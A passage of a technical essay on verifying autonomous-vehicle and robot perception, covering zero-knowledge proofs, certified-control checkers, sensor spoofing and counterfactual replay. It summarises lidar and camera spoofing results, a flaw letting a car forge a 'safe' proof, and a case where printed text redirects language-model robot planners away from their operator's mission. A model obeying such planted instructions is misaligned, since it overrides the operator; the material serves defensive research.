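
A neural network consists mainly of very long sums, and a technique called sumcheck lets a verifier check one without adding it up. Suppose a table contains 3, 1, 4 and 2, which add up to 10, but the prover claims the total is 11. The verifier asks for a straight line whose value at 0 is the sum of the first two numbers and whose value at 1 is the sum of the last two. The true line is $4 + 2z$. To support the claim of 11, the prover has to send another line, such as $5 + z$, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 11. The verifier then picks a random $z$. At $z = 1{,}000$, for example, the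 true line gives 2,004 and the false one gives 1,005. Two different lines meet at no more than one point, here $z = 1$, so the false claim goes undetected only if the verifier picks 1 from billions of possible values.

Each round halves the number of terms, so a billion terms take 30 rounds. The verifier then compares a single value with the commitment. For operations that aren't sums, such as setting negative numbers to zero, the proof shows that every input-output pair appears in a table of permitted pairs.

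| Method | What the verifier has to trust | What the verifier has to see | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted hardware | The chip vendor, the protected area and its key | A signed statement and a list of approved versions | Little |
| Recomputation | That the saved frames and model are the ones the car used | The frames and the whole model | About one more run of the model |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The cryptography, the translation of the model into equations and, in some systems, whoever made the keys | The proof and the commitment to the weights | Milliseconds to many hours |

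*Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026) compares proving and rerunning one block of a language model. Generating a proof took 40.9 seconds and checking it took 0.18 seconds, while running the block again took 0.09 seconds. An auditor who is allowed to see the weights can therefore rerun the block in half the time it takes to check the proof. The proof is worth making only when the maker won't show the weights or when the public has to be able to check.

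### Hermes' Seal

Hasan and colleagues avoid most of the computation by leaving the neural network out of their proof. The proof starts from the detector's output and shows that it satisfies a rule written by an "enforcing authority", which they suggest could be a regulator such as NHTSA. The car makes the proof, and anyone nearby can check it.

In their main example, a car detects a stop sign on a winding road and broadcasts the sign's position to the cars behind. It also proves that its detection score reaches a threshold and that it is further from the sign than its stopping distance. The formula for that distance is Or's without the safety margin and with a braking deceleration of $\mu g$, where $\mu$ is the friction between tyre and road and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. At 30 mph, with a one-second reaction time and a friction of 0.75, the stopping distance is 25.6 metres.

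The receiver sees the type of object, the sign's coordinates, the car's distance from the sign, the required stopping distance, the time and a flag marked safe or unsafe. The car hides its detection score, the box around the sign, and its own speed, heading and coordinates. But if the rule fixes the friction and the reaction time, anyone who receives the required stopping distance of 25.6 metres can solve the formula for the speed and get 30 mph.

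To build the proof, the authority translates the rule into a circuit, a fixed set of equations that each set the product of two quantities equal to a third. The equations work only with whole numbers, so a score of 0.75 becomes 75. Division is also hard to express in this form, so a circuit usually takes the quotient and remainder from the prover and checks them by multiplication.

Let $x$ be 1 if the score reaches the threshold and 0 if it doesn't, and let $y$ be 1 if the car is far enough from the sign. The published circuit sets the flag to "not $x$, or $y$", which in arithmetic is

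$$\text{SAFE} = 1 - x(1 - y)$$

The written rule is different, since it requires both $x$ and $y$.

| Sign detected | Car far enough away | Written rule | Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Safe | Safe |
| Yes | No | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| No | Yes | Unsafe | Safe |
| No | No | Unsafe | Safe |

A car whose detector scores the sign below the threshold can therefore send a valid proof that it is safe while it drives straight at the sign. The published circuit also compares the two distances without calculating either from the hidden speed and coordinates. A car could enter a stopping distance of 5 metres, whatever its speed, and produce a valid proof that it is further away than that. A few more equations would fix both faults, but a verifier who checks only the proof would not notice them, so the table of methods lists the translation into equations among the things to trust.

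The authority then generates the keys for making and checking proofs. The process uses secret random numbers, and anyone who kept them could forge proofs, so every driver has to trust the authority to delete them. (Hasan and colleagues suggest splitting this step among several organisations, or using other proof systems that reduce or avoid the problem.)

The proof system, Groth16, produces proofs of about 128 bytes. On a desktop computer with an Nvidia RTX 4070 graphics card, preparing the inputs took 3 milliseconds, making the proof took 5 and checking it took 1. Without the graphics card, the three steps took 7, 11 and 3 milliseconds. A lidar that makes ten sweeps a second allows 100 milliseconds per sweep, which is ample for one object. Handling 50 objects one after another would take 400 milliseconds, too slow to keep up with the lidar, unless a single circuit covered the whole list.

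The circuit also outputs a hash of the hidden values combined with a secret random number. After an accident, the authority can order the car's operator to reveal those values, then check them against the hash. This may be more useful to an investigator than the proof, because the hash locks in the score and box the car used before anyone knows there will be a dispute.

Their other example tests a detector on a set of standard images. The car proves that its detections match the known objects well enough, without revealing the detections. In the trial run, the detector reported 16 objects in five images. Fifteen were correct and one did not exist. The images contained 20 real objects, five of them critical to safety. The detector missed one of those five, so the proof correctly showed a failure. The proof took 87 milliseconds to make.

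However, the correct answers are among the public inputs, so a dishonest car could pass by presenting them as its own detections. More generally, Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that their system does not enforce that the claimed model ran on real sensor data. They propose trusted hardware as future work to close this gap, and they leave sensor spoofing out of scope. Hermes' Seal therefore shows that the numbers the car entered satisfy a circuit, but it supports neither the source claim nor the computation claim.

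### How much of the perception software can be proved today

Proving that the network itself ran is far slower, and Xia and colleagues give two reasons. Graphics processors are built for short, approximate numbers, while proofs need exact arithmetic on large whole numbers. The proof must also account for every intermediate value in the network, and these values take up much more space than the weights.

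The results below come from different computers, so they can only be compared roughly. The last column shows how far a car travels at 50 km/h during one proof.

| Computation | Image size in pixels | Time to make the proof | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule on one detection (Hermes' Seal) | None | 8 ms | 11 cm |
| VGG-16 classifier (zkPyTorch) | 32 × 32 | 2.2 s | 31 m |
| ResNet-50 classifier (ZKTorch) | 224 × 224 | 1 h 45 min | 87 km |
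| RetinaNet object detector (ZKTorch) | 800 × 800 | 14 h 44 min | 737 km |

The VGG-16 result is from Polyhedra, which develops zkPyTorch and ran the test on a single processor core. An older system, zkCNN, took 88.3 seconds for a VGG-16 network, according to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026). But VGG-16 only labels what is in a picture, and the detector's images have 625 times as many pixels as those in Polyhedra's test.

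The last two rows come from *ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025). RetinaNet is the closest of these networks to what a car needs, since it draws boxes around objects. Its proof took almost 15 hours on a server with 64 threads and 4 terabytes of memory. Checking the proof took another 20 minutes, although it was only 99 kilobytes. A car would need more than half a million such servers to keep up with ten frames a second.

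Newer methods reduce these times, but not by enough. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) cuts a network into groups of layers and proves the groups in parallel. The prover commits to the values that pass from one group to the next, and the proofs for both groups must use the same commitment, so nobody can change the values in between. On three image networks, this was up to 3.25 times faster than zkCNN. With the same speedup, the detector's proof would still take four and a half hours.

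Proofs for language models are further ahead. Solberg's prover takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that Solberg compares with his own, also hides the weights, and its designers proved the security of its protocol in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. ZKTorch's times are from an ordinary processor in 2025, so much of the gap may exist because nobody has yet done the same work for images. If a detector that runs in 50 milliseconds could reach Solberg's ratio, a proof would take 2 to 2.5 seconds. That would be a huge improvement, but in that time the car covers around 30 metres, which is how far away the pedestrian in the worked example was when the lidar first captured her.

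Proofs don't have to be generated in real time if they are only needed after an accident. The late run in the worked example lasted 2.34 seconds and contained 24 sweeps. If each sweep took as long to prove as the RetinaNet image, one server could prove all 24 in about 15 days, and 24 servers could do it overnight. Both are short compared with a lawsuit that runs for years. So proving a full-size detector is already practical for a handful of frames, provided that the car saved them.

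However, proving systems first convert the network to whole numbers. Chen and colleagues found that this caused almost no loss of accuracy, with RetinaNet's score on a standard test falling from 0.3757 to 0.3753. Solberg's conversion of one language model had a larger effect, and the converted model's top-ranked next word matched the original's at only 86.3% of positions. If the car drove with the original network, a proof about the converted one shows only what a similar network detected, and the two may disagree on the borderline detection at issue in the lawsuit. To avoid this mismatch, the maker should run the whole-number version in the car.

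The proof also has to refer to the signed frame, or the maker could prove that the model ran correctly on some other picture. This means hashing the frame inside the proof, which used to take a lot of computation. Solberg reports 2.8 microseconds for each step of a hash function called BLAKE3. An 800 × 800 colour image needs about 32,000 steps, or roughly 0.1 seconds, which is now little time compared with the network's part of the proof. The sensor would have to use the same hash function.

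A maker can therefore prove simple rules about detections in real time, and perhaps the tracker's arithmetic, which takes little computation compared with a neural network. Proofs take seconds for small classifiers and hours for full-size camera detectors, and none of these results covers a lidar network. Of the three methods, only trusted hardware is fast enough to attest to the network's computation before the car brakes.

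### A correct computation of a wrong answer

A proof can be valid even when the model outputs "no pedestrian" for a signed sweep that contains one. The proof establishes that $y = F(W, x)$, meaning that the model $F$ with weights $W$ produced the output $y$ from the sweep $x$. It doesn't establish that $y$ equals the correct answer, $T(x)$, because no equation in the proof contains $T$. Engineers use a neural network because they can't write down $T$ exactly.

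RetinaNet illustrates how far apart the two can be. Its score of about 0.375 is on a scale where 1 means finding every object, inventing none and drawing each box accurately. (It does not mean that the network is wrong five times out of eight, since a sloppy box also costs points.)

Even so, a valid proof of "no pedestrian" can be excellent evidence for the injured person, and may be the best evidence against a maker that adopted such proofs to defend itself. If an expert can find her echoes in the signed sweep, the proof and the sweep together show that the signal claim holds but the object claim fails. The maker then can't blame a broken sensor, a corrupted file or an unapproved version of the software, and the remaining explanation is that the model missed her.

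### False signals

The sweep can also be wrong before the model receives it. A sensor with a signing key signs whatever it measures, so if someone sends it false light or radio waves, it signs a false scene. The signature, the start-up checks, the proof and the auditor's recomputation will all still pass.

Researchers have successfully spoofed real lidars in tests. In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (2024), Takami Sato and colleagues tested nine lidar models. Earlier attacks had relied on assumptions that no longer held for the eight newer models, because of features such as irregular pulse timing. But the researchers also found a different kind of attack that worked on more of the models. A year later, in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle at High Speed and Long Distance*, they made real objects disappear from the lidar data of a car driving at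 60 km/h. They succeeded at least 96% of the time and could start the attack from 110 metres away.

Cameras are vulnerable too. In *Invisible Reflections* (2024), Sato and colleagues used infrared light, which people can't see, to make cameras misread traffic signs. The attack worked in up to 100% of indoor trials and at least 80.5% of outdoor trials with a moving vehicle. Their proposed defence, which looks for physical traces of the light in the image, detected 96% of the attacks. Laboratory results may overstate the danger to commercial cars. When Wang and colleagues (2025) tried published attacks on the sign recognition in these cars, some worked every time on a particular system, but most did much worse than originally reported. One likely reason is that the cars' software keeps a detected sign in memory after the car has passed the place where it first detected the sign.

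A false object and a missing one create different problems for an investigator. If someone makes the lidar report a pedestrian who isn't there, the log looks like the Solent case, in which a machine reacted correctly to a danger that didn't exist. If someone hides a real pedestrian, her echoes may be absent from the signed sweep, in which case even the signal claim appears to fail and the maker appears to have an honest defence.

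The main protection against falsified data from one sensor is comparison with the others. An attacker who erases a pedestrian from the lidar data also has to make the radar and camera data match, and those sensors work on different physical principles. But working sensors often disagree, as the radar and the forward camera did in Tempe. A check that raised an alarm at every mismatch would be useless, so it has to tolerate some disagreement, and a careful attacker can try to stay within that tolerance.

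An investigator can spend months working out which sensor to trust, a decision the car has to make in milliseconds. Interference often leaves traces in the raw signal, such as echoes that are too strong or a hole in the point cloud where the road should be. These traces are preserved in the raw frames but not in a list of detected objects, and a signature on the frames at least assures the investigator that nobody altered them afterwards. A recording from outside the car, such as another vehicle's radar or a street camera, is even better evidence because the attacker was probably not targeting it.

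## Requiring evidence before the machine may act

In the late run, the car hits the pedestrian because its software detects her a second too late. Signed frames and proofs help an investigator establish this afterwards, but they don't slow the car down. A blocking layer uses some of the same evidence before the car acts. The controller (here, the main driving software) must give a small checker evidence that its next action is safe, and the checker determines whether the command reaches the motors.

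Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) developed this design for cars in *Certified Control*. They want a checker that engineers can verify completely, that intervenes whenever the car is in real danger, and that otherwise leaves the car alone. They argue that no checker can do all this if it has to interpret the sensor data itself. Their example is snow, which produces echoes close to the lidar. A simple rule, such as stopping when a tenth of the echoes are close, could miss a motorcycle that covers less than a tenth of the view and still stop the car for thick snow on an empty road. Software that can tell snowflakes from motorcycles would do better, but engineers would then have to verify that software.

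Finding an answer is often much harder than checking one, as with a sudoku, so the controller does the finding, using any algorithms its makers like. It selects lidar points that support the claim that the path is clear, leaves out those from snowflakes, and sends the selection to the checker with the proposed action as a runtime certificate. The lidar signs its points, so the controller can choose which ones to send but can't fabricate any.

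### Checking that the path is clear

An echo from 60 metres away is physical evidence that nothing blocked the line between the lidar and that point. If enough of these lines run close together, no large obstacle fits between them. The controller arranges its points in horizontal rows, and the checker projects them onto an imaginary upright screen at the car's stopping distance. It then tests three things:

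- Distance: every point is at least as far away as the stopping distance.
- Spread: the rows reach across the whole lane and cover the height the car needs.
- Density: neighbouring points in a row are at most $g$ apart, neighbouring rows are at most $r$ apart, and no point strays more than $e$ from the height of its row.

If the points pass, any obstacle within the stopping distance that is both wider than $g$ and taller than the largest vertical gap would have blocked at least one line. The paper gives that vertical gap as $r + e$. However, a point in the upper row can stray upwards while one in the lower row strays downwards, so the gap can be as large as

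$$r + 2e$$

With rows 20 cm apart and strays of up to 3 cm, that is 26 cm instead of 23. The difference would rarely matter on a road, but two proofs did not reveal it. Jackson and colleagues proved by hand that the code follows the rules and used an automatic prover for the geometry, but only for points along a single line. They argued informally for the step from the line to the screen.

The certificate also contains the limits, including the stopping distance and the permitted gaps, and the published code doesn't check where they came from. A faulty controller could pass by listing one-metre gaps as acceptable. A checker in a real car would have to store the limits itself and calculate the stopping distance from a reliable speed reading.

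Jackson and colleagues mounted a real lidar on a one-tenth-scale model car and dropped confetti in front of it to simulate snow. The controller removed isolated points as snowflakes, and the checker accepted the remaining points when the way was clear. The researchers then laid out plastic cables to represent fallen branches and altered the controller so that it wrongly removed those points too. This left a gap in the points, so the checker refused the certificate. The researchers don't give the number of runs, so the tests demonstrate the method but don't measure its reliability. The checker is much smaller than the controller, with 32 lines of code compared with 2,162.

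The researchers did not include signing in the model car but timed it separately. Signing and checking 100 points took 1.4 milliseconds with a secret shared by the lidar and the checker, 18 milliseconds with Ed25519 signatures and 506 milliseconds with RSA. A car at 50 km/h travels 2 cm, 25 cm and 7 metres in those times. The researchers prefer the shared secret. That is sensible for control, but it provides weaker evidence in court because either holder of the secret could forge the authentication codes.

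The checker can still miss small or thin obstacles. The model car's lidar has rows 2 degrees apart, which is 80 cm at a distance of 23 metres, so a person lying on the road could fit between two rows. The checker is also likely to reject a clear road, because it needs an echo from beyond the stopping distance along every line. If the lidar is 1.8 metres above the road, a line that is still 1.5 metres up at 23 metres doesn't reach the asphalt until 138 metres. An empty road may well return no echo from that distance, and the checker can't treat a missing echo as a clear path.

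### Lane lines from a camera

The lidar certificate is useful only if the controller has located the lane correctly, so Jackson and colleagues designed another certificate for the lane's location. It contains a camera image, two curves for the edges of the lane as seen from above, the matrix that converts between the two views, and brightness thresholds. The checker first tests whether the curves are parallel and the right distance apart, which is 12 feet on an American freeway. It then picks out bright edges in the image and slides a thin filter, shaped like the proposed line, across them. The best match must be strong and lie on the proposed line.

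The researchers tested the checker on recorded drives with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. It caught several wrong lane lines, all of which openpilot corrected within a few seconds. It also rejected correct lines when cars queuing at a traffic light hid the markings and when a line had faded. The researchers reply that a designer willing to rely on faded lines can relax the test. That is logically fair, but the designer then has to choose between stopping at worn paint and accepting weaker evidence.

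Each check took 0.18 seconds on a laptop, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 2.5 metres. The researchers consider this too slow for a production car. In a version with signed and timestamped images, the checker stopped the car if no certificate arrived for 0.8 seconds. A car at 50 km/h covers 11 metres in that time, more than the 9.3 metres the prompt run had to spare.

A camera image can't show whether a line is on the ground. Sunlight along a concrete barrier can look like a lane marking, and Jackson and colleagues cite footage of a Tesla that nearly hit such a barrier. They therefore added lidar points along each proposed line and had the checker test whether those points lie on the road surface. The checker correctly rejected a line of tape on a raised platform. But the controller calculates where the road surface is, so the check would not catch a mistake in that calculation.

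There is little sign that anyone has since put certified control into a full-size car. But robotics researchers have adopted its idea of separating a complicated finder from a simple checker.

### Clear path and recognised hazard

Suppose the car in the late run had been fitted with a checker for the lidar certificate. The car needs 20.7 metres to stop, or 22.7 with a 2-metre margin. In the sweep at 0.6 seconds the pedestrian is 21.7 metres away, so the controller can't produce a valid certificate. If the checker adds no delay, the car starts braking at 1.1 seconds and stops about a metre short of her.

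The driving software detects the pedestrian at 1.12 seconds, after the brakes have come on, so the claim that it detected her before braking is false, even though she is unhurt. An accepted certificate is evidence that no obstacle above a certain size was in the path, but a refused one shows only that this evidence was missing. The reason could be a pedestrian, a snowstorm, a worn lane line or a bug in the controller.

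An investigator could learn more from knowing which test failed. If the distance test failed, the certificate contains a signed point 21.7 metres ahead, which comes close to supporting the object claim. If the density test failed, the certificate shows only a gap where the controller left points out. The recorder should therefore keep refused certificates together with the full sweep, including the points the controller discarded.

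Requiring positive evidence also gives some protection against spoofing. If an attack erases a pedestrian's echoes without replacing them, the checker blocks the action because data is missing, but an attack that plants false echoes farther away would still succeed.

The certificate covers only the present, so in Tempe a certificate for the car's own lane could have remained valid until the woman walking across from the next lane entered it. If she did so when the software first placed her partly in the car's path, 1.5 seconds before impact, she was about 28 metres away. With a half-second delay and braking at 7 m/s², the car would still have hit her, but at roughly 40 km/h instead of 63, which might have saved her life.

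### A certificate for braking

A certificate for the statement "I braked because of this object" would need different contents. The signal and object claims would need signed points that cluster at her position over several sweeps and cover an area too large for a snowflake. The danger claim would need her velocity and the car's speed, so that a checker can recalculate whether their paths cross. The timing claim would need the hash link described earlier between the object list and the brake command.

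A checker can do all of that with simple arithmetic if it only has to confirm that something solid was there. Confirming that it was a pedestrian takes a classifier, which reintroduces software that nobody can verify. The claim that the pedestrian changed what the machine did is even harder to check, because the certificate would have to show what the planner would have done without her. The checker could test this by running the planner again, but that would take as much work as the original planning.

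Such a certificate would be valuable in a record, but it should not be a condition for emergency braking. Braking matters most when perception is unreliable, which is also when the system is least able to assemble good evidence. Uber's one-second action suppression in effect imposed such a condition.

A better rule requires evidence for the car to carry on, but not for it to slow down. Certified control follows this rule, since its checker triggers a stop when evidence is missing. The car can brake at once and assemble the evidence for braking while the brakes take effect.

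### Checkers with their own perception

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the checker its own detector, an approach that Jackson and colleagues had rejected. The detector uses a geometric algorithm rather than a neural network. It groups lidar points into obstacles without classifying them, since a car can avoid an obstacle without identifying it. When the main software misses an obstacle in a dangerous position, the checker overrides the software and stops the car.

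The advantage is a bound that engineers can prove. The algorithm always detects an obstacle of height $y$ at distance $x$ if

$$y \ge kx + b$$

where $k$ and $b$ depend on the lidar and the algorithm's settings. With invented values of $k = 0.01$ and $b = 5$ cm, it would detect anything 30 cm tall within 25 metres. The half-second delay, braking and margin used above then allow a top speed of about 53 km/h. The detector took 40 milliseconds per sweep on one core of an embedded processor, which is 56 cm of travel at 50 km/h.

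An override also leaves better evidence than a refused certificate. The checker's log contains an obstacle and its position that are missing from the driving software's list, so together they record the missed detection that an ordinary log leaves out. The override is still not evidence that the driving software recognised the hazard.

Perception Simplex has the disadvantage that Jackson and colleagues predicted. It treats everything in view as a reason to brake, and its only response is a full stop. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) concede that this can badly reduce performance even when the main software is working. Their new design lets the checker use the lane lines that the main software detects. The checker brakes for an obstacle in the car's lane, releases the accelerator for one in the next lane, and ignores the rest. Before taking over, it can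 also send the obstacle's position to the planner and give the planner a chance to find a safe route.

Safety engineers normally forbid a checker to rely on software it can't verify. Bansal and colleagues prove that borrowing the lane lines is safe if lane detection works and only obstacle detection fails. If both fail, the result is worse than with a separate checker. Let $f_1$ be the chance that a lane fault causes a system failure directly, $f_2$ the chance that a missed obstacle does, and $f_3$ the chance that the lane fault also disables the checker. The probability of failure is then

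$$f_1 + f_2 f_3 - f_1 f_2 f_3$$

With all three at one half, this comes to 62.5%, compared with 50% for Perception Simplex and 75% with no checker.

The guarantee therefore depends heavily on how often both detectors fail together. In the test system, one neural network produces both outputs from the same sensors, so glare or fog could plausibly spoil both. The guarantee also assumes working sensors and stationary obstacles. It extends to traffic moving away from the car, but the paper leaves crossing traffic, such as a pedestrian stepping off the kerb, as an open problem.

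### Looking for disagreement

Another kind of monitor compares the outputs of perception modules with one another. If the camera software places the car in one spot and the map-matching software places it in another, at least one of them is wrong. Antonante and colleagues set out how much testing it takes to find the culprit. To identify up to $t$ faulty modules among $n$, a system needs

$$n \ge 2t + 1$$

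and at least $t$ other modules must test each one. (There is a further condition on how the tests connect groups of modules.) Finding two faults thus takes at least five modules, with at least two testers each. The ring of five processors described earlier has enough members, but only one tester for each.

These comparisons are fast enough to run while the car drives, but they are a poor basis for blocking a particular command. Modules that share a mistake raise no alarm, and when modules disagree, the monitor may not be able to distinguish a hazard from a broken sensor. Slowing down is a reasonable response to disagreement because it gains time in either case.

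### Authorising a robot's actions

Robots in recent work often take instructions in ordinary language, and a large AI model plans their movements. *LEAP* (Fan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) puts a proof checker between the plan and the arm. A language model describes in the proof language Lean every acceptable motion for a task. A solver then looks for a motion, and a verifier tests it against the description before the arm moves.

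Uncertain quantities enter as ranges. To hold a mug between two fingertips, for example, the grip has to satisfy

$$2\mu N \ge mg$$

where $\mu$ is the friction, $N$ the force of each finger, $m$ the mug's mass and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. If the mass could be anything from 0.32 to 0.40 kg, the verifier must use 0.40. It gives its strongest certificate only if every condition holds for every value in every range. The robot can also run less certain plans if its operator allows them.

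In a test with a real arm, LEAP put a ball into a bowl and the bowl onto a plate in 13 of 15 attempts. GPT-6 Astra, controlling the arm directly, succeeded in 5. On a simulated benchmark called RoboDojo, LEAP ran only motions that Lean had certified and succeeded in 73.8% of episodes. Episodes in which it found no motion to certify counted as failures. As Fan and colleagues explain, a certificate doesn't cover whether the true scene lies within the assumed ranges, or whether the arm follows its commands. A language model also writes a new description for each task, whereas engineers fix the form of a certified-control certificate in advance.

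*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) deals with safe but unapproved actions. In its example, an operator sends a delivery robot to Room 101, but a printed notice tells it to go to Room 103. The route to Room 103 is safe, so a safety check allows it. AuthGuard-R requires the operator to sign the mission and compares every action with it, so text that the camera reads can't change the destination. A separate gate checks safety.

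Two language models followed such false instructions in 109 of 240 trials, and the gate rejected all 109 of the resulting actions. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed them in 23 of 120 trials and Qwen2.5 7B in 86 of 120, a difference that is a good argument for putting the check outside the model. But a signed mission is only evidence of permission, and it supports none of the five claims about perceiving a hazard.

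### Needless stops

A checker can refuse a safe action or approve an unsafe one, and reducing one error tends to increase the other. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIER*, measured this for a robot arm's checker using simulated sensor scores. The checker lets the arm proceed only if the scores for vision, contact and slipping pass fixed thresholds. They tested it on 120 safe situations and 120 unsafe ones. In the unsafe situations, the arm was not touching the object or the object was slipping.

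| Checker and test | Safe actions refused | Unsafe actions approved |
|---|---|---|
| PIER, noisy scores, vision only | 31 of 120 | 97 of 120 |
| PIER, noisy scores, vision and touch | 57 of 120 | 5 of 120 |
| The same, with one more look after a refusal | 18 of 120 | 7 of 120 |
| PIER, half-second-old false scores, rejecting data older than 0.1 s | 120 of 120 | 0 of 120 |
| PIER, fresh but false scores | 0 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
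| LEAP, recorded motions of a real arm | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| AuthGuard-R, prepared test actions | 0 of 7 | 0 of 11 |

Adding touch makes the checker much safer but nearly doubles the needless refusals. Another look removes most of those refusals but adds two wrong approvals, because it also gives unsafe actions another chance to be approved. The scores come from artificial noise, so the trade-off is more informative than the exact rates.

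The zeros for LEAP and AuthGuard-R come from very small tests. Even if LEAP refused 18% of good motions, it would have about a 5% chance of accepting 15 out of 15. In a larger test, Fan and colleagues checked recordings of robots doing five kinds of task. LEAP accepted 98% to 100% of them when it had plenty of examples for setting its limits. With only three examples, acceptance fell to 87% and 67% on the two tasks that needed a fitted container size. The researchers had video for 28 of the 58 rejected recordings, and the robot had succeeded in every one, so LEAP would have blocked those motions needlessly if it had been used as a gate.

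A car would need a far lower error rate. A checker that makes ten decisions a second makes 3.6 million in 100 hours of driving, so one needless stop in that time is an error rate of about one in 3.6 million. Requiring three refusals in a row before stopping would reduce errors from random noise, but it would delay stops by 0.2 seconds. It would help less with a faded lane line, which can cause errors in many consecutive frames.

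Allowing for measurement uncertainty also causes needless stops. In Or's design, the checker subtracts the uncertainty from the measured clearance before comparing it with the stopping distance. His warehouse robot needs 0.95 metres to stop. If it measures 1.10 metres of clear floor, give or take 0.20, the checker has to assume 0.90 and refuse, although the floor is probably clear.

### Delay, dangerous stops and shared errors

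Delay makes needless stops more likely because a checker must require more clear road. The lane check's 0.18 seconds, for example, would add 2.5 metres. Chepuri and Srivastava point out that rare long pauses can harm control even when the average delay is small, but they report no timings for their own gate.

Stopping can also be dangerous. Suppose a checker makes a car brake at 7 m/s² from 110 km/h on a motorway. A driver following one second behind, who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes just as hard, will hit it. Jackson and colleagues accept that blocking is more problematic when the intervention is risky, and mention the Ariane 5 rocket, whose guidance system shut itself down after a software error. The driverless taxi in San Francisco did its worst damage while pulling over, a manoeuvre meant to reduce the risk.

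Blocking is therefore easiest to justify for machines that can stop with little risk or disruption, such as a warehouse robot at walking pace or an arm above a table. For a car on a motorway, a checker that first eases off the accelerator seems better than one that can only stop. AuthGuard-R blocks ordinary actions when its own software fails, but still allows a short list of emergency actions that the operator has approved in advance, including stopping and releasing a dangerous grip. An attacker can still keep a robot idle with a stream of false warnings.

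The most serious weakness is an error that the controller and the checker share. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 ways of checking robot behaviour, concludes that formal rules can give strong guarantees only where the estimates of the machine's surroundings and the physical assumptions are right. With PIER's fresh but false scores, the extreme case, the checker approved all 120 unsafe actions. Chepuri and Srivastava describe the same limit for their own proofs. If the robot's software reports Room 101 while the robot is in Room 103, a correct check may approve an action in the wrong room. The separate safety gate may not help, because it can rely on the same report.

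## Whether the perception caused the action

Neither a checker nor a tamper-evident log establishes why a car braked. A hash link between the object list and the brake command can prove that the pedestrian was on the list the planner used. But the list also included the car ahead and several parked vans, and the planner's inputs also included the traffic lights. To find out whether the pedestrian made a difference, somebody has to rerun the software without her.

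### Replaying the drive without the hazard

In a counterfactual replay, an investigator removes the hazard from the recorded input, runs the same software from the same internal state, and compares the two actions:

$$a = D(x, s, r), \qquad a' = D(x', s, r)$$

Here $D$ is the driving software, $x$ the recorded sensor data, $s$ the internal state at the start of the replay, and $r$ the random numbers the software drew. $x'$ is the same sensor data with the hazard removed. If $a$ is "brake" and $a'$ is "carry on", the hazard changed the software's decision.

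The saved state matters because driving software keeps data from earlier frames. If the replay starts after the software has begun tracking the pedestrian, deleting her from the later frames leaves her track in memory, and a tracker like Autoware's can keep extrapolating it. The car may then brake for someone no longer in the data. The simplest fix is to start the replay before she first appeared. The images that UN Regulation No. 185 will require begin seven seconds before the triggering event, which is often early enough, but images alone are not enough to fully replay a car that relies on lidar.

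A rerun has to use the exact software version the machine was running, including the model's weights and settings. A rerun on newer software, as Uber did with the Tempe data, doesn't explain what the old software did.

The software also has to produce the same output each time it runs on the same recording. Many planners use random numbers to sample possible paths, so the recorder must save the seed that generates them. Rounding differences between processors and changes in the order messages arrive can also alter the result. An investigator should therefore replay the unedited recording first. If that doesn't reproduce the logged command, the edited replay is weak evidence of what caused the action.

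Even a harmless change to the input can alter the output. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, removed objects one at a time from more than 80,000 simulated scenes and reran PlanT 2.0, an open-source planner that takes a list of objects instead of images. Merely listing the same objects in a different order could shift the planned speed or path. They therefore counted an object as relevant only if

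$$\max\left(\frac{\Delta v}{2.0 \text{ m/s}},\ \frac{\Delta p}{1.5 \text{ m}}\right) > 1$$

where $\Delta v$ is the change in planned speed and $\Delta p$ the average shift in the planned path. Reordering alone exceeded each limit only 1% of the time. If removing a pedestrian raises the planned speed from 8 to 13.9 m/s, the result is about 3 and she counts as relevant. If it raises the speed from 12.5 to 13.9 m/s, the result is 0.7 and she doesn't, although the car may well have been easing off for her.

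*What Do They See* (2026) deals with the same problem in Alpamayo 1, a driving model that can produce many different trajectories for one scene. The paper's method removes each object from a front-camera image, reruns the model, and compares the shift in trajectory with the spread of trajectories the model produces for the original image.

Deleting a pedestrian from an image is harder than deleting her from a list because an editor has to fill in the road behind her. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, compared three such editors. Five people each rated 100 clips on a five-point scale for realism, complete removal, leftover effects and damage to the rest of the picture. The best editor, ObjectClear, averaged 4.61, and the others 3.65 and 3.40. ObjectClear also removes shadows, reflections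 and glare, which could otherwise reveal the missing object. The researchers still had to discard some edits, such as those where red glare remained from a removed vehicle's tail-lights. A car with lidar and radar would need matching edits to those data, or it might brake because its sensors disagreed.

An edit can also change the action just by altering the image, even if the object removed was irrelevant. In *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026), researchers masked objects in driving scenes and showed them to vision-language models, which take images and text. The models changed their decisions about as often when the masked object was irrelevant as when it mattered, while people changed theirs only when it mattered. An investigator who removes the pedestrian should therefore also remove something of similar size that shouldn't matter, such as a litter bin, and compare the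 results. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) uses changes in lighting as the harmless edit. It also records the direction of each change in the plan, because a car that speeds up when a pedestrian appears is responding to her, but in the wrong way.

The result also depends on where the investigator makes the edit. Deleting the pedestrian from the object list tests whether the detection made a difference, while deleting her from the sensor data tests whether her echoes or pixels did. In the earlier example, the detector misses a pedestrian but draws a box around a shadow in front of her. Deleting the box would prevent the braking but deleting her pixels would not, so the two edits together would show that the machine braked for the shadow. Autoware's planner also receives raw obstacle points, so deleting only the list entry may change nothing.

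A replay is valid only until the replayed car does something different from the real one. If the real car braked and the replayed car drives on, the next recorded frame shows the road from a place the replayed car would already have left. The investigator should therefore compare the commands at the moment of the braking decision and use a simulator for anything later. Slow robots are easier to test because an engineer can put the robot back in the same aisle, remove the box and let it drive again.

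### When something else would also have stopped the car

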